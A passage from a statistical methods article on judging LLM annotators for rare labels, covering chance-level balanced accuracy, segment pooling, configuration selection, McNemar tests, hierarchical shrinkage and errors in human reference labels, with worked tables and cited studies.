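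Plain accuracy doesn't help either, because an annotator that always answers "no" on this segment passes every threshold in the table.

Brain researchers often train and test on overlapping parts of one data set, and Ali and Olivetti's simulations show that the binomial test then gives too many false alarms in small samples. An LLM annotator with a fixed prompt avoids this problem because it learns nothing from the test labels. But the binomial test no longer applies if a researcher chose the prompt because it scored well on those labels. Mari and colleagues' results show how much accuracy can drop on new data. Within the original data, their models told painful from neutral scenes with 61% accuracy and painful from neutral faces with 67%, but neither model exceeded chance on recordings from a later session.

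### Two annotators at 1% prevalence

A classifier can score significantly above chance and still perform poorly. Nyssen gives an example with four classes in which a classifier labels only half of the items correctly, yet the p-value is 0.0085. When the label is rare, an annotator can perform much worse than this and still score significantly above 0.5. Suppose an annotator flags 7% of positives and 5% of negatives, for a balanced accuracy of 0.51. With 1,000 positives and many more negatives, that score would usually be significantly above 0.5. But at 1% prevalence, only 1.4% of the annotator's flags would be correct, compared with 1% for items picked at random (calculated here).

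An annotator that scores further above 0.5 is also not always more useful. The two annotators below are hypothetical, with figures calculated here for 10,000 items, 100 of them positive.

| | Cautious annotator | Liberal annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Positives flagged | 10 | 80 |
| Negatives flagged | 10 | 1,980 |
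| Precision | 50% | 4% |

A team that wants examples of a rare behaviour would have to read two flagged items for each real case with the cautious annotator and 26 with the liberal one. If the team needs to find most of the cases and can read 2,060 items, the liberal annotator is clearly better, since the cautious one misses 90 of the 100 real cases.

The cautious annotator is also better than the liberal one at comparing two models that each show the behaviour in about 1% of responses. The factor J/√(y(1 − y)), which determines how easily an annotator detects a difference, is 2.22 for the cautious annotator and 1.48 for the liberal one, so the liberal annotator would need about 2.2 times as many responses to detect the same difference. Rejecting every annotator with a score near 0.5 would therefore discard the better one for this purpose.

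Even a proper test might not distinguish the cautious annotator from one with no skill. In a random sample of 1,000 items with 10 positives, the cautious annotator has a 35% chance of missing all 10. It would then score 0.5 or slightly less, as an annotator with no skill might.

### What a score near 0.5 can mean

A score near 0.5 can come from an annotator that has no skill, from a skilled one that rarely flags anything, or from a sample with too few positives to tell. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but the counts usually do. (The first two rows are invented, the third is configuration A on work conversations, and all figures are calculated here.)

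| | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval | Precision | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 40 of 200 | 1,960 of 9,800 | 0.50 | 0.47 to 0.53 | 2% | 2% |
| Caution | 20 of 200 | 10 of 9,800 | 0.55 | 0.53 to 0.57 | 67% | 2% |
| Too little data | 0 of 2 | 9 of 248 | 0.48 | 0.47 to 0.81 | 0% | 0.8% |

A team should first check the number of positives. If there are only a few, the interval will be wide and the score supports no conclusion. If there are many, the team can then compare sensitivity with the false positive rate. An annotator without skill has similar values for both, so its precision is about equal to the prevalence. A cautious annotator has low values for both, but its sensitivity is many times higher than its false positive rate, so its precision is far above the prevalence. In an enriched sample, the team should compare sensitivity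 with the false positive rate and not rely on precision, which depends on how many positives the team added.

If an annotator gives a rating or confidence score, lowering the cut-off for "yes" on separate labelled data can show whether it scores near 0.5 because it is too cautious about saying "yes". A cautious annotator should then catch many more positives with few extra false positives. If the annotator has no skill, its true and false positive rates will rise by about the same amount.

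A high p-value can mean that an annotator has no skill or that there is too little data to detect it. *Better-than-chance classification for signal detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2021) gives evidence that testing whether a classifier's accuracy beats chance can be less likely to detect a difference between groups than a test designed for that purpose. An annotator that fails the test may therefore still have some skill.

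A Bayes factor can provide evidence for either conclusion. It divides the probability of the observed counts if the two sets of labels are associated by their probability if they are independent. Olivetti and colleagues recommend a cautious version that takes the lowest value over a range of priors. The simplest case of their formula, which treats all values of the two rates as equally plausible, is

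Bayes factor = (items + 1) / [(positives + 1) × (negatives + 1) × P]

where P is the probability that random flags would catch exactly the observed number of positives. For the segment with 4 positives and 40 flags, catching none gives a Bayes factor of 0.50, which favours independence by only 2 to 1. Catching three gives 8.4, or about 8 to 1 in favour of an association (calculated here). Four positives can't provide strong evidence that an annotator has no skill.

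Scores slightly below 0.5 need the same care. A negative J in a small sample may be due to chance, although Collot and colleagues interpret negative values as systematic misclassification. Reversing configuration A's labels on the 250 work conversations would flag 241 of them and raise the score only from 0.482 to 0.518 (calculated here).

### What the threshold is good for

A constant chance level is still an advantage of balanced accuracy. Van de Bijl and colleagues define the Dutch Draw baseline as the best expected score an annotator can get by flagging a random share of the items. For accuracy, this baseline is 0.883 on a bank marketing data set with 12% positives and 0.555 on a set of banknotes with 44% positives. For F1, it is 0.209 and 0.616. For balanced accuracy, it is 0.5 on both. A reader can therefore compare a balanced accuracy with guessing without knowing the prevalence, but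 can't do that with an accuracy of 0.90 or an F1 of 0.40.

They call the baseline a minimal requirement for any new model and consider failure to beat it a major warning sign. That is reasonable when the test set is large, but the baseline is an average and doesn't show how much scores vary around it by chance. Their demonstration used data from 303 heart patients and tested on 10% of them. Two standard algorithms fell below the baseline for F1, but with about 30 test patients this could be bad luck.

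With enough positives, comparing balanced accuracy with 0.5 is a valid minimum check, and a good annotator doesn't need many to pass it. An annotator with the running example's sensitivity of 0.60 and false positive rate of 0.05 would pass Fisher's test at the 5% level about 82% of the time with 4 positives among 200 items, and about 99% of the time with 10 among 500 (calculated here). However, measuring balanced accuracy to within 0.05 can take 96 positives.

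Failure can also be informative if the sample is large enough. With 20 positives and 61 flags, an annotator has to catch four positives to pass. An annotator with a true sensitivity of 0.60 would catch fewer than four in about one of every 20,000 samples (calculated here), so a failure would practically rule out that sensitivity, but it wouldn't rule out a cautious annotator with a sensitivity of 0.10.

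## Comparing many segments and configurations

In a table of 300 scores, some will look very good or very bad by chance. The way a researcher fills gaps in the table, counts its entries or averages them can also create patterns that have nothing to do with skill. (Examples in this section that don't name a study are invented or come from the running example, and their figures are calculated here.)

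### Segments without positives

Sensitivity is the share of positives labeled correctly, so sensitivity and balanced accuracy are both undefined in a segment with no positives. Such segments are common when the label is rare. If a researcher splits the running example's 1,000 items at random into 30 equal segments, about half will contain none of the 20 positives.

Software may return a score even when a segment has no positives. The documentation of scikit-learn's Python function *balanced_accuracy_score* defines the score as the average recall over the classes and doesn't mention missing classes. In the source code, the function computes recall for each class, drops any undefined value and averages the rest, which leaves only specificity in a segment without positives. An annotator that flags 5% of such a segment scores 0.95, and one that flags nothing scores 1.0. The function issues a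 warning, but it is easy to overlook among 300 scores. The formula in the documentation of the R package mlr3 gives the same result.

These values distort any average that includes them. An annotator that flags 6.1% of items at random would average about 0.72 over the 30 segments instead of 0.5.

Sebastiani, who has published on evaluation measures, raised the problem with scikit-learn's developers and pointed out that the obvious fixes give different results. If specificity is 0.95, ignoring the missing sensitivity gives a balanced accuracy of 0.95, while counting it as 1 gives 0.975. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, is exactly 0 when the reference has no positives and the annotator flags at least one item. The same labels can therefore score near 1 on balanced accuracy and 0 on kappa, although they contain no information about sensitivity.

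When a segment has no positives, the balanced accuracy function returns one minus the flag rate, which is often among the highest scores in the table. Counting the positives before calling the function catches these cases. The table should then list balanced accuracy as "undefined" and give the specificity separately, and averages of balanced accuracy should exclude the segment.

### Counting segments above 0.5

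Researchers sometimes summarize a table by counting the segments where the annotator's balanced accuracy exceeds 0.5. Suppose there are 20 segments, each with 4 positives among 200 items. Each segment's null distribution depends heavily on the flag rate, and so does the count.

| Annotator | Flag rate | Expected number of segments above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, 4 flags per segment | 2% | 1.6 of 20 |
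| Guesses, 40 flags per segment | 20% | 11.9 of 20 |
| Guesses, 196 flags per segment | 98% | 18.4 of 20 |
| Cautious: sensitivity 0.10, false positive rate 0.001 | 0.3% | 6.9 of 20 |
| Running example: sensitivity 0.60, false positive rate 0.05 | 6.1% | 19.5 of 20 |

By this count, an annotator that guesses with a 20% flag rate looks better than the cautious annotator, which has real skill. A sign test makes the problem worse because it assumes that a useless annotator is equally likely to score above or below 0.5. When 18 of 20 segments score above 0.5, the test gives a p-value of 0.0002, but an annotator that flags nearly everything at random can reach 18 quite easily.

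A better summary is the total number of true positives across all segments, compared with the number expected from random flagging. With 40 flags in each segment, random flagging would catch an average of 0.8 positives per segment, or 16 of the 80 overall, and the total would have a standard deviation of 3.6. An annotator that caught 24 would average only 1.2 per segment, too few to stand out in any single segment. But an annotator that guessed would catch 24 or more only about 2% of the time.

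### Pooling segments with different prevalence

Adding up the counts across segments and computing a single balanced accuracy avoids tiny denominators, but it can make a useless annotator look skilled. In the next example, the annotator flags items at random within each segment, but at a higher rate in segment A. The counts are expected values, so they may not be whole numbers.

| | Segment A | Segment B | Pooled |
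|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Positives | 200 | 10 | 210 |
| Flag rate | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Positives flagged | 60 | 0.2 | 60.2 |
| Negatives flagged | 240 | 19.8 | 259.8 |
| Sensitivity | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.287 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.145 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.571 |

Most positives are in segment A, where the annotator's flag rate is high, while more than half of the negatives are in segment B, where it is low. The pooled sensitivity is therefore higher than the pooled false positive rate. If the two flag rates were swapped, the pooled score would be 0.429.

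An ordinary permutation test doesn't detect this. It shuffles the labels across all 2,000 items, and by that standard the annotator scores more than five standard deviations above chance. Flags and labels are associated, but the association comes entirely from differences between segments. If the segments are topics, the annotator has only learned which topic is riskier, and a researcher who knows each item's topic could find that out without a language model.

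To test for skill within segments, a researcher can shuffle the reference labels only among items of the same segment and recompute the pooled score after each shuffle. In this example, the shuffled scores centre on 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a pooled score of 0.571 is what guessing would produce on average. A score above about 0.60 would be evidence of skill. Segments without positives need no special handling, because shuffling leaves their labels unchanged. The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is a standard approximation that needs no simulation.

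The warning sign is a pooled score above most of the segment scores, together with flag rates that rise with prevalence.

### Averages over segments

To get one number for skill within segments, a researcher can average the segment scores, weighting them equally or by their number of positives. The choice matters even for the small four-topic table from the beginning, where configurations A and B each caught 12 of the 20 positives.

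| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled counts | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| Simple average of the four topics | 0.649 | 0.700 |
| Average weighted by positives | 0.766 | 0.764 |

The simple average puts B ahead by 0.05, almost entirely because of the one work conversation that B caught and A missed. The simple average gives the single positive in the programming segment as much influence as all 11 in the relationships segment. If every topic had the true error rates of the running example, the standard error would be 0.081 for the simple average and 0.055 for the weighted average.

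Weighting segments by their number of positives reproduces the pooled sensitivity, but it computes specificity as if the negatives were spread over the segments in the same proportions as the positives, which removes the artefact of pooling. In the example with segments A and B, the weighted sensitivity and the weighted false positive rate are both 0.287, so balanced accuracy is 0.5. A simple average makes sense when every segment matters equally, such as when each is a language a product must support. Each segment then needs enough positives.

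Machine learning researchers have a similar problem with cross-validation, which splits the data into several "folds" and tests on each in turn. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, show how much F1 can depend on the way results from the folds are combined. They trained a classifier on 1,504 news texts, 15 of them positive, with four folds. The F1 was 69% when they averaged it over the folds, 73% when they averaged precision and recall first, and 58% when they added up the counts. They found that only adding up the counts avoids bias.

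In their example, balanced accuracy is 0.962 averaged over the folds and 0.960 from the total counts (calculated here). The two methods give similar results because each fold has nearly the same number of positives and negatives. Their advice to total the counts doesn't carry over to topics or languages, because such segments can differ in prevalence and flag rate, which makes pooling misleading. Folds differ only by chance, since they are random parts of one data set.

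Forman and Scholz's warning about undefined values does apply here. In a second example, the classifier flagged nothing in one of the four folds, which left precision undefined there. Counting that fold's F1 as zero gave an average of 67%, skipping the fold gave 89%, and computing F1 from the total counts gave 77%. Skipping the fold raised the score because it removed data on which the classifier had failed. But an annotator can't fail on sensitivity in a segment without positives, so leaving that segment out of an average of balanced accuracy doesn't favour the annotator in this way.

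### The best of many configurations

Suppose a team tries 20 configurations on a sample with 10 positives and many negatives, and each configuration flags 20% of items at random, independently of the others. The best of the 20 will have a balanced accuracy of about 0.63 on average. This expected best score rises with more configurations and falls with more positives.

| Configurations tried | Expected best score, 10 positives | Expected best score, 50 positives |
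|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The top score among good configurations is inflated in the same way. If 20 configurations all had the running example's true error rates, and so a true balanced accuracy of 0.775, we would expect the best of them to score about 0.87 on a sample with 20 positives. In practice the inflation is usually smaller, because reworded prompts for the same model tend to make mistakes on the same items.

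The cleanest remedy is to choose the configuration on one labelled sample and report its score on another that wasn't used to choose it. Holding out a second sample is hard when positives are scarce, because a team that splits 20 positives in half has only 10 left for the final score.

If the team can't set aside a second sample, it can adjust the significance level for the number of configurations it tests. With 10 positives and a 20% flag rate, a configuration that flags items at random has a 3.3% chance of catching five or more positives, a result that would count as significant at the 5% level. Among 20 such configurations, the chance that at least one catches five or more is 49%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/20 = 0.0025 here. At that level, a configuration must catch at least seven of the 10 positives.

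A permutation test of the best score is less strict when configurations resemble one another. The researcher shuffles the reference labels, scores every configuration against them, records only the best score, and repeats this thousands of times. The recorded scores show how high the best score would be if no configuration had any skill. Scoring every configuration against the same shuffled labels accounts for their similarity.

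Both corrections make real skill harder to detect. A configuration with a sensitivity of 0.60 would catch at least seven of 10 positives only 38% of the time. The corrections also test only whether the best configuration beats guessing, but a team usually wants to know whether it beats the runner-up.

### Comparing two configurations on the same positives

As with the two pairs of published judges, only the items on which two configurations disagree contribute to the difference between their scores. McNemar's test uses just those items. In its exact form, the steps are:

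1. Take the positives and count those that only configuration A flagged (b) and those that only configuration B flagged (c). Ignore the rest.
2. If the two configurations are equally sensitive, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a coin.
3. Compute the probability that b + c tosses would split at least as unevenly as b and c did, in either direction. This is the p-value for a difference in sensitivity.
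4. Repeat the steps on the negatives to compare specificity.

Suppose A and B have equal specificity, but A catches 15 of 20 positives and B catches 9, so A leads by 0.15 in balanced accuracy. If A catches every positive B catches, then b = 6 and c = 0, and the p-value is 0.031. If B catches one positive that A misses, then b = 7 and c = 1, and the p-value is 0.070. The scores are identical in both cases, so a table of scores isn't enough to run the test.

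With five disagreements, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.0625, so no segment with five or fewer positives can show a significant difference in sensitivity at the 5% level. This includes the work conversations on which B seemed to be 0.25 ahead of A.

McNemar's test on all items at once compares plain accuracy, so when positives are rare, disagreements about negatives usually decide the result. Separate tests on positives and negatives can favour different judges. In case 1 from Collot and colleagues, sensitivity favours judge A, with a p-value of about 0.045 even if the two judges' flags overlap as little as possible, while specificity clearly favours judge B.

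To test the difference in balanced accuracy itself, a researcher can swap the two configurations' labels on each item with probability one half, then recompute the difference. Repeating this many times gives the spread of differences to expect if the configurations were interchangeable. A team comparing many pairs still has to correct for the number of comparisons.

### Hierarchical models

Two positives are too few to estimate a segment's sensitivity well on their own, but a hierarchical model can also use the other segments, which provide some information about its likely value. Brodersen, Mathys and colleagues (2012) developed such models in *Bayesian Mixed-Effects Inference on Classification Performance in Hierarchical Data Sets* for studies that train and test a classifier separately on each person in a group. When the models are applied to LLM annotators, each segment is treated the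 way those studies treat a person.

The model has two levels. At the lower level, each segment has its own true sensitivity, and the number of positives that the annotator catches varies around it by chance. At the upper level, the true sensitivities of all segments come from a common distribution, for example a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, which the model estimates from the data. For given values of α and β, the estimate for one segment is

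estimated sensitivity = (true positives + α) / (positives + α + β)

This estimate lies between the segment's own rate and the average rate, α/(α + β). It stays close to the segment's own rate when the segment has many positives, and moves towards the average, or "shrinks", when it has few. Specificity has its own distribution, and averaging sensitivity and specificity gives balanced accuracy.

Four topics are too few to estimate α and β well, so the next table uses assumed values of α = 6 and β = 4. These give an average sensitivity of 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.15 between topics. The table shows configuration A and leaves specificity as observed, since every topic has more than 200 negatives.

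| Segment | Positives flagged | Balanced accuracy, observed | Balanced accuracy after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 8 of 11 | 0.822 | 0.792 |
| Health | 4 of 6 | 0.805 | 0.784 |
| Work | 0 of 2 | 0.482 | 0.732 |
| Programming | 0 of 1 | 0.488 | 0.761 |

The apparent failures on work and programming conversations largely disappear, because missing three positives is weak evidence that the annotator does worse on these topics than on the others. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) applies the idea to the difference in accuracy between two classifiers on many data sets. It proves that shrunken estimates have a lower mean squared error than separate ones, even when cross-validation makes the results correlated.

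A lower average error doesn't guarantee a better estimate for every segment. The model treats the segments as exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the researcher has no reason to expect any one of them to differ from the others in a particular direction. If an annotator fails on programming conversations, shrinkage will hide the failure until that segment has enough positives to reveal it. A researcher who suspects such a difference can add it to the model, for example by giving technical and personal topics different averages.

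The model also assumes a shape for the common distribution. A single bell-shaped curve fits badly if the annotator works well in most languages and not at all in two of them. The simplest version treats sensitivity and specificity as unrelated across segments, but an annotator that flags more freely in some segments will have higher sensitivity and lower specificity there. Brodersen and colleagues also describe a version that lets the two be correlated.

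Hierarchical models also give a more realistic interval for the average. In a poster on this work, Brodersen (2012) shows that ignoring differences between people makes the interval for the population too narrow. The same applies to segments. If true balanced accuracy varies between segments with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average over 20 segments, used as an estimate for segments in general, has a standard error of at least 0.022, no matter how many positives each segment contains.

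### What configuration choices do to research findings

Baumann and colleagues' study of "LLM hacking" shows how much a conclusion can depend on the configuration. For each hypothesis, they tested whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran one regression with the human labels and one with each configuration's labels, and counted a wrong conclusion when the two differed in significance or direction. They used five to seven prompts per task with every model.

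For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a significant difference in the human labels, at least one configuration produced one. For 98.1% of the significant differences, at least one configuration hid the difference, and for 68.3%, at least one reversed it. A dishonest researcher could therefore almost always get the desired result, but the percentages are this high partly because there were about 97 configurations per task. If each configuration had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, 99% of hypotheses would have at least one (calculated here).

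The results for single configurations are stronger evidence against the models. Depending on the model, labels from a single configuration showed a difference that the human labels didn't for 26% to 33% of hypotheses, compared with 8% for labels assigned at random. A likely reason is that the models' errors are systematic and differ between the groups being compared. Some of these "false" differences may be real but too small to reach significance in the human labels, though the study reports that its estimates held up in checks for this.

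Choosing a configuration with a high score gave limited protection against wrong conclusions. A regression explained 15% of the variance in wrong conclusions. The annotator's weighted F1 accounted for about 8% of that explained variance, and the type of prompt for about 0.1%. In one task, weighted F1 was 0.93, but the conclusion was wrong half of the time. Weighted F1 is also a poor guide for rare labels because it weights each class by its frequency. At 2% prevalence, an annotator that always answers "no" has a weighted F1 of 0.97 (calculated here).

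Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 combinations of remedies. Choosing the best model on a human-labelled subsample lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to about the intended level, but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no LLM labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Even 100 human labels kept false positives to around 10%, but this is little help with a rare label, because 100 random items at 1% prevalence contain one positive on average.

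Their advice on configurations is to fix the models, prompts and settings before the analysis, report every combination tried, and show how the result varies across them. This advice applies at any prevalence. It also applies to newer models, because picking the best of many noisy results inflates the score whichever model produced them.

### Rare codes in student dialogues

*When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes a table that compares language models on real data with rare labels. Medical students questioned a simulated patient played by ChatGPT, and two medical experts assigned the students' messages to 12 codes, such as routine background questions or summaries of what the patient had said. The researchers gave the models the codebook but no training examples and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and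 1 is perfect. The table's last column shows how rare some codes are in a separate sample of 500 messages.

| Code | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | Positives in 500 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine background question | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 331 |
| Symptom characteristics | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 119 |
| Question based on disease mechanism | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 11 |
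| Relevant response to diagnostic information | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 4 |
| Summarizing and integrating | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Simple restating | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Repeated question | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 1 |

Agreement was near zero on several rare codes, but rarity alone doesn't explain this, since all four models did fairly well on summaries, which are also rare. The best model also varied by code. GPT-4o led on both common codes but trailed DeepSeek-V3.1 and even the much smaller Qwen3-8B on summaries. Smaller classifiers trained on labelled messages did better than the LLMs on common codes, but also scored zero on some rare ones until the researchers gave rare codes more weight in training.

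The values come without intervals, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. A kappa can depend on very few positives, even in a sample of 500 messages like the one Li and colleagues used to test a workflow combining a trained classifier, GPT-4o and human experts. Summaries had only two positives and a kappa of 0.67, which is the value for finding one of the two with no false positives (calculated here). Without false positives, kappa would have been 0 if the workflow had found neither and 1 if it had found both. The workflow's largest gain, from 0.55 to 0.75, was on a code with five positives.

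In another test, on 500 messages chosen for their rare codes, Li and colleagues asked the models a separate yes/no question for each code. Kappa was 0 for the three codes that are normally the most common, including routine background questions. The researchers correctly attribute the zeros to the lack of positives for those codes in the sample, not to the models.

A better prompt may also help with some codes and not with others. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* tested four models with increasingly detailed prompts on nine codes. Only adding descriptions of the codes brought marked improvements, and these were uneven across codes. The study divided 263 comments among four human annotators, and a model replaced one of them in each run, so it labelled about 66 comments (calculated here). If a code applied to 5% of those, a prompt's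 score on it would depend on about three positives.

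## Errors in the human labels and comparison with human annotators

So far the human labels have counted as correct. People make mistakes too, and a small error rate is enough to fill a rare class with items that don't belong in it. (Examples in this section that don't name a study are invented, and their figures are calculated here.)

Suppose people label 10,000 items, of which 200 really have the property. They correctly label 90% of these real positives and 98% of the real negatives.

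| | People: yes | People: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really positive | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Really negative | 196 | 9,604 | 9,800 |
| Total | 376 | 9,624 | 10,000 |

More than half of the 376 reference positives (196) are labeling errors. An LLM annotator that labeled every item correctly would leave those 196 unflagged, and each would count as a miss, lowering its measured sensitivity.

### How much the score shrinks

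Let p be the precision of the reference labels, the share of reference positives that are real. Let q be their negative predictive value, the share of reference negatives that really lack the property. Assume also that the annotator's mistakes are independent of the people's mistakes once the truth is fixed, so an item that fooled a person is no more likely than others of its class to fool the annotator. The annotator then flags real positives at its true sensitivity and real negatives at its true false positive rate, whatever the people said about them:

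observed sensitivity = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false positive rate

observed false positive rate = (1 − q) × sensitivity + q × false positive rate

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed J = (p + q − 1) × true J

In the example, p is 0.479 and q is 0.998, so the factor is 0.477. A perfect annotator, with a true J of 1, therefore has an observed J of 0.477 and an observed balanced accuracy of 0.74. In the next table, only the prevalence changes, and the human annotators' error rates stay fixed. The last column is for the annotator from the running example, whose true balanced accuracy is 0.775.

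| True prevalence | Precision of reference labels | Factor | Perfect annotator scores | Running example scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 2% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

Balanced accuracy is therefore independent of prevalence only if the reference labels are correct. An annotator with the same true error rates on two topics would score 0.75 on the topic with 20% positives and 0.59 on the topic with 1%. A researcher comparing these scores might wrongly conclude that the annotator performs worse on the second topic.

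When positives are rare, people's false positives cause nearly all of the damage. The factor would be 0.998 if the people in the example missed 10% of the positives but never labelled a negative as positive, and 0.505 if they found every positive but still mislabelled 2% of the negatives. For a rare label, the factor is therefore roughly the precision of the reference labels.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, show the same effect in simulations of radiology. The roles are reversed in their setup, because a language model produces the reference labels from radiologists' reports, and researchers use those labels to score a second model that reads the images. At 10% prevalence, with reference labels that had perfect sensitivity but only 90% specificity, a flawless image model had an observed sensitivity of about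 53%, while its observed specificity stayed above 98%. (The paper's abstract gives the label specificity as 95%, but the results section gives 90%, which agrees with the formula. At 95%, observed sensitivity would be 69%.) For a finding present in 2% of patients, mislabelling 2% of the negatives would roughly halve observed sensitivity.

### What the errors leave intact

The factor p + q − 1 depends on the reference labels, not the annotator. The scores of all annotators on the same sample therefore shrink toward 0.5 by the same factor, so on average the best annotator still comes first. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove this for the balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy. They also show that, among all weighted sums of the false positive and false negative rates, only those with equal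 weights have a linear relation to their true value under every such contamination of the labels.

This is a reason to use balanced accuracy when a team wants to rank annotators but doubts its labels. However, the gaps between annotators shrink along with the scores, while chance variation stays about the same. When the gaps shrink to 0.477 of their true size, the team needs roughly four times as many reference positives to detect a given true difference.

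Dividing the observed J by the factor recovers the true J, but the team would have to know the people's specificity very precisely. In the running example, the observed score of 0.63 corrects to 0.85 if the team assumes a specificity of 0.97, to 0.775 if it assumes 0.98, and to 0.70 if it assumes 0.99.

Improving the labels works better, and for a rare label it can take little extra work, because the errors that matter are all among the reference positives. Suppose a second person with the same error rates checks the 376 items that the first labelled positive, and only items that both label positive stay positive. About 162 real positives and 4 false ones remain. The factor rises from 0.48 to 0.97, and a perfect annotator now scores 0.99. This requires 376 labels on top of the original 10,000. The gain will be smaller if the two people tend to wrongly label the same items positive.

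The second person should check all the reference positives, not just those that the annotator left unflagged. Teams often review only the disagreements between the annotator and the reference. This can correct only the label mistakes that lower the annotator's score, and it misses cases where the annotator and the human labelers made the same mistake.

### When people and model make the same mistakes

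Independence between human and model errors is a strong assumption. A sarcastic post can mislead both a person and a language model, and a vague definition in the codebook can push both towards the same wrong label. Such shared errors can change the score substantially. To see this, we can keep the running example's annotator, which flags 120 of the 200 real positives and 490 of the 9,800 real negatives, and vary only how far its mistakes coincide with the human annotators' mistakes.

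| Overlap of mistakes | Reference positives flagged | Reference negatives flagged | Observed balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As small as possible | 100 of 376 | 510 of 9,624 | 0.61 |
| Independent | 118 of 376 | 492 of 9,624 | 0.63 |
| As large as possible | 316 of 376 | 294 of 9,624 | 0.90 |

The true score is 0.775 in every row. Independent mistakes lower the observed score, but mistakes shared with the human labels can push it well above the true score, because the annotator gets credit for matching any of the 196 false reference positives. In the extreme case, an annotator that reproduced every human label, mistakes included, would score 1.0, while one that was always right would score 0.74. The ranking that Menon and colleagues guarantee no longer holds, since their result covers only labels whose errors depend solely on an item's true class.

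The problem also occurs with more common labels. In an illustration by Chavoshi and colleagues, 30% of cases are positive, the reference labels have 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the model has 80% sensitivity and specificity. The model's observed balanced accuracy could range from 0.68 to 0.90, depending on how much its errors overlap with those in the reference labels (calculated here from their definitions).

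An observed score can therefore be too low or too high, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. Re-examining a sample of reference positives, both flagged and unflagged, shows how many are false and whether the annotator tends to flag the false ones. It also helps if the people label the items without seeing the annotator's answer, which might influence theirs.

### Error rates that change with prevalence

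Even with perfect reference labels, the true sensitivity and specificity may differ between a segment where the property is common and one where it is rare. Chavoshi and colleagues cite earlier medical research in which diagnostic performance varied with disease prevalence. Prevalence needn't be the cause, since a population with more cases often has a different mix of cases too.

Suppose an annotator flags 90% of blatant positives and 30% of subtle ones. It also flags 20% of negatives that touch on the topic and 1% of those that don't.

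| | Common in the segment | Rare in the segment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives that are blatant | 80% | 20% |
| Share of negatives that touch on the topic | 50% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Specificity | 0.895 | 0.98 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The annotator treats each kind of item the same way in both segments, but its balanced accuracy differs between them by 0.14. A different mix of item kinds could reverse which segment scores higher.

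A lower score on a rare segment therefore has at least two possible explanations besides chance: false positives among the reference labels, or harder cases. These call for different responses, and rechecking the reference positives usually shows which explanation applies. The problem is in the labels if most of the positives turn out to be false, and in the annotator if they are real but subtle.

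### Scoring people as well

If a perfect annotator would score only 0.74, a rule such as "accept any annotator above 0.8" would reject even a perfect annotator. This ceiling is usually unknown, but a researcher can measure a person's score against the same labels. In the 2% example, another person with the same error rates, working independently, would score 0.71. The running example's 0.63 is still lower, but it looks much less like a failure compared with 0.71 than with 1.0.

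Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this idea into a formal procedure. The question is whether an LLM represents a group of annotators at least as well as one of its own members does, after some allowance for the lower cost of the LLM. At least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them, and so does the LLM. Then:

1. Set one person aside. For each item, compute the share of the remaining people who agree with the LLM, and the share who agree with the person set aside.
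2. Count how often the LLM's share is at least as high as the person's, and how often the person's is at least as high as the LLM's. A tie counts for both. These two proportions are the "advantage probabilities".
3. Test whether the LLM's advantage probability exceeds the person's minus a margin ε, using a one-sided paired t-test. The suggested margin is 0.2 if the people are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled annotators and 0.1 if they are crowd-workers.
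4. Repeat this for every person, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

To compare several LLMs, they average each one's advantage probability over all the human annotators. They tested six models from 2024 or earlier, and at least one passed on nine of ten datasets, though some needed examples in the prompt.

### Why "no" every time can pass

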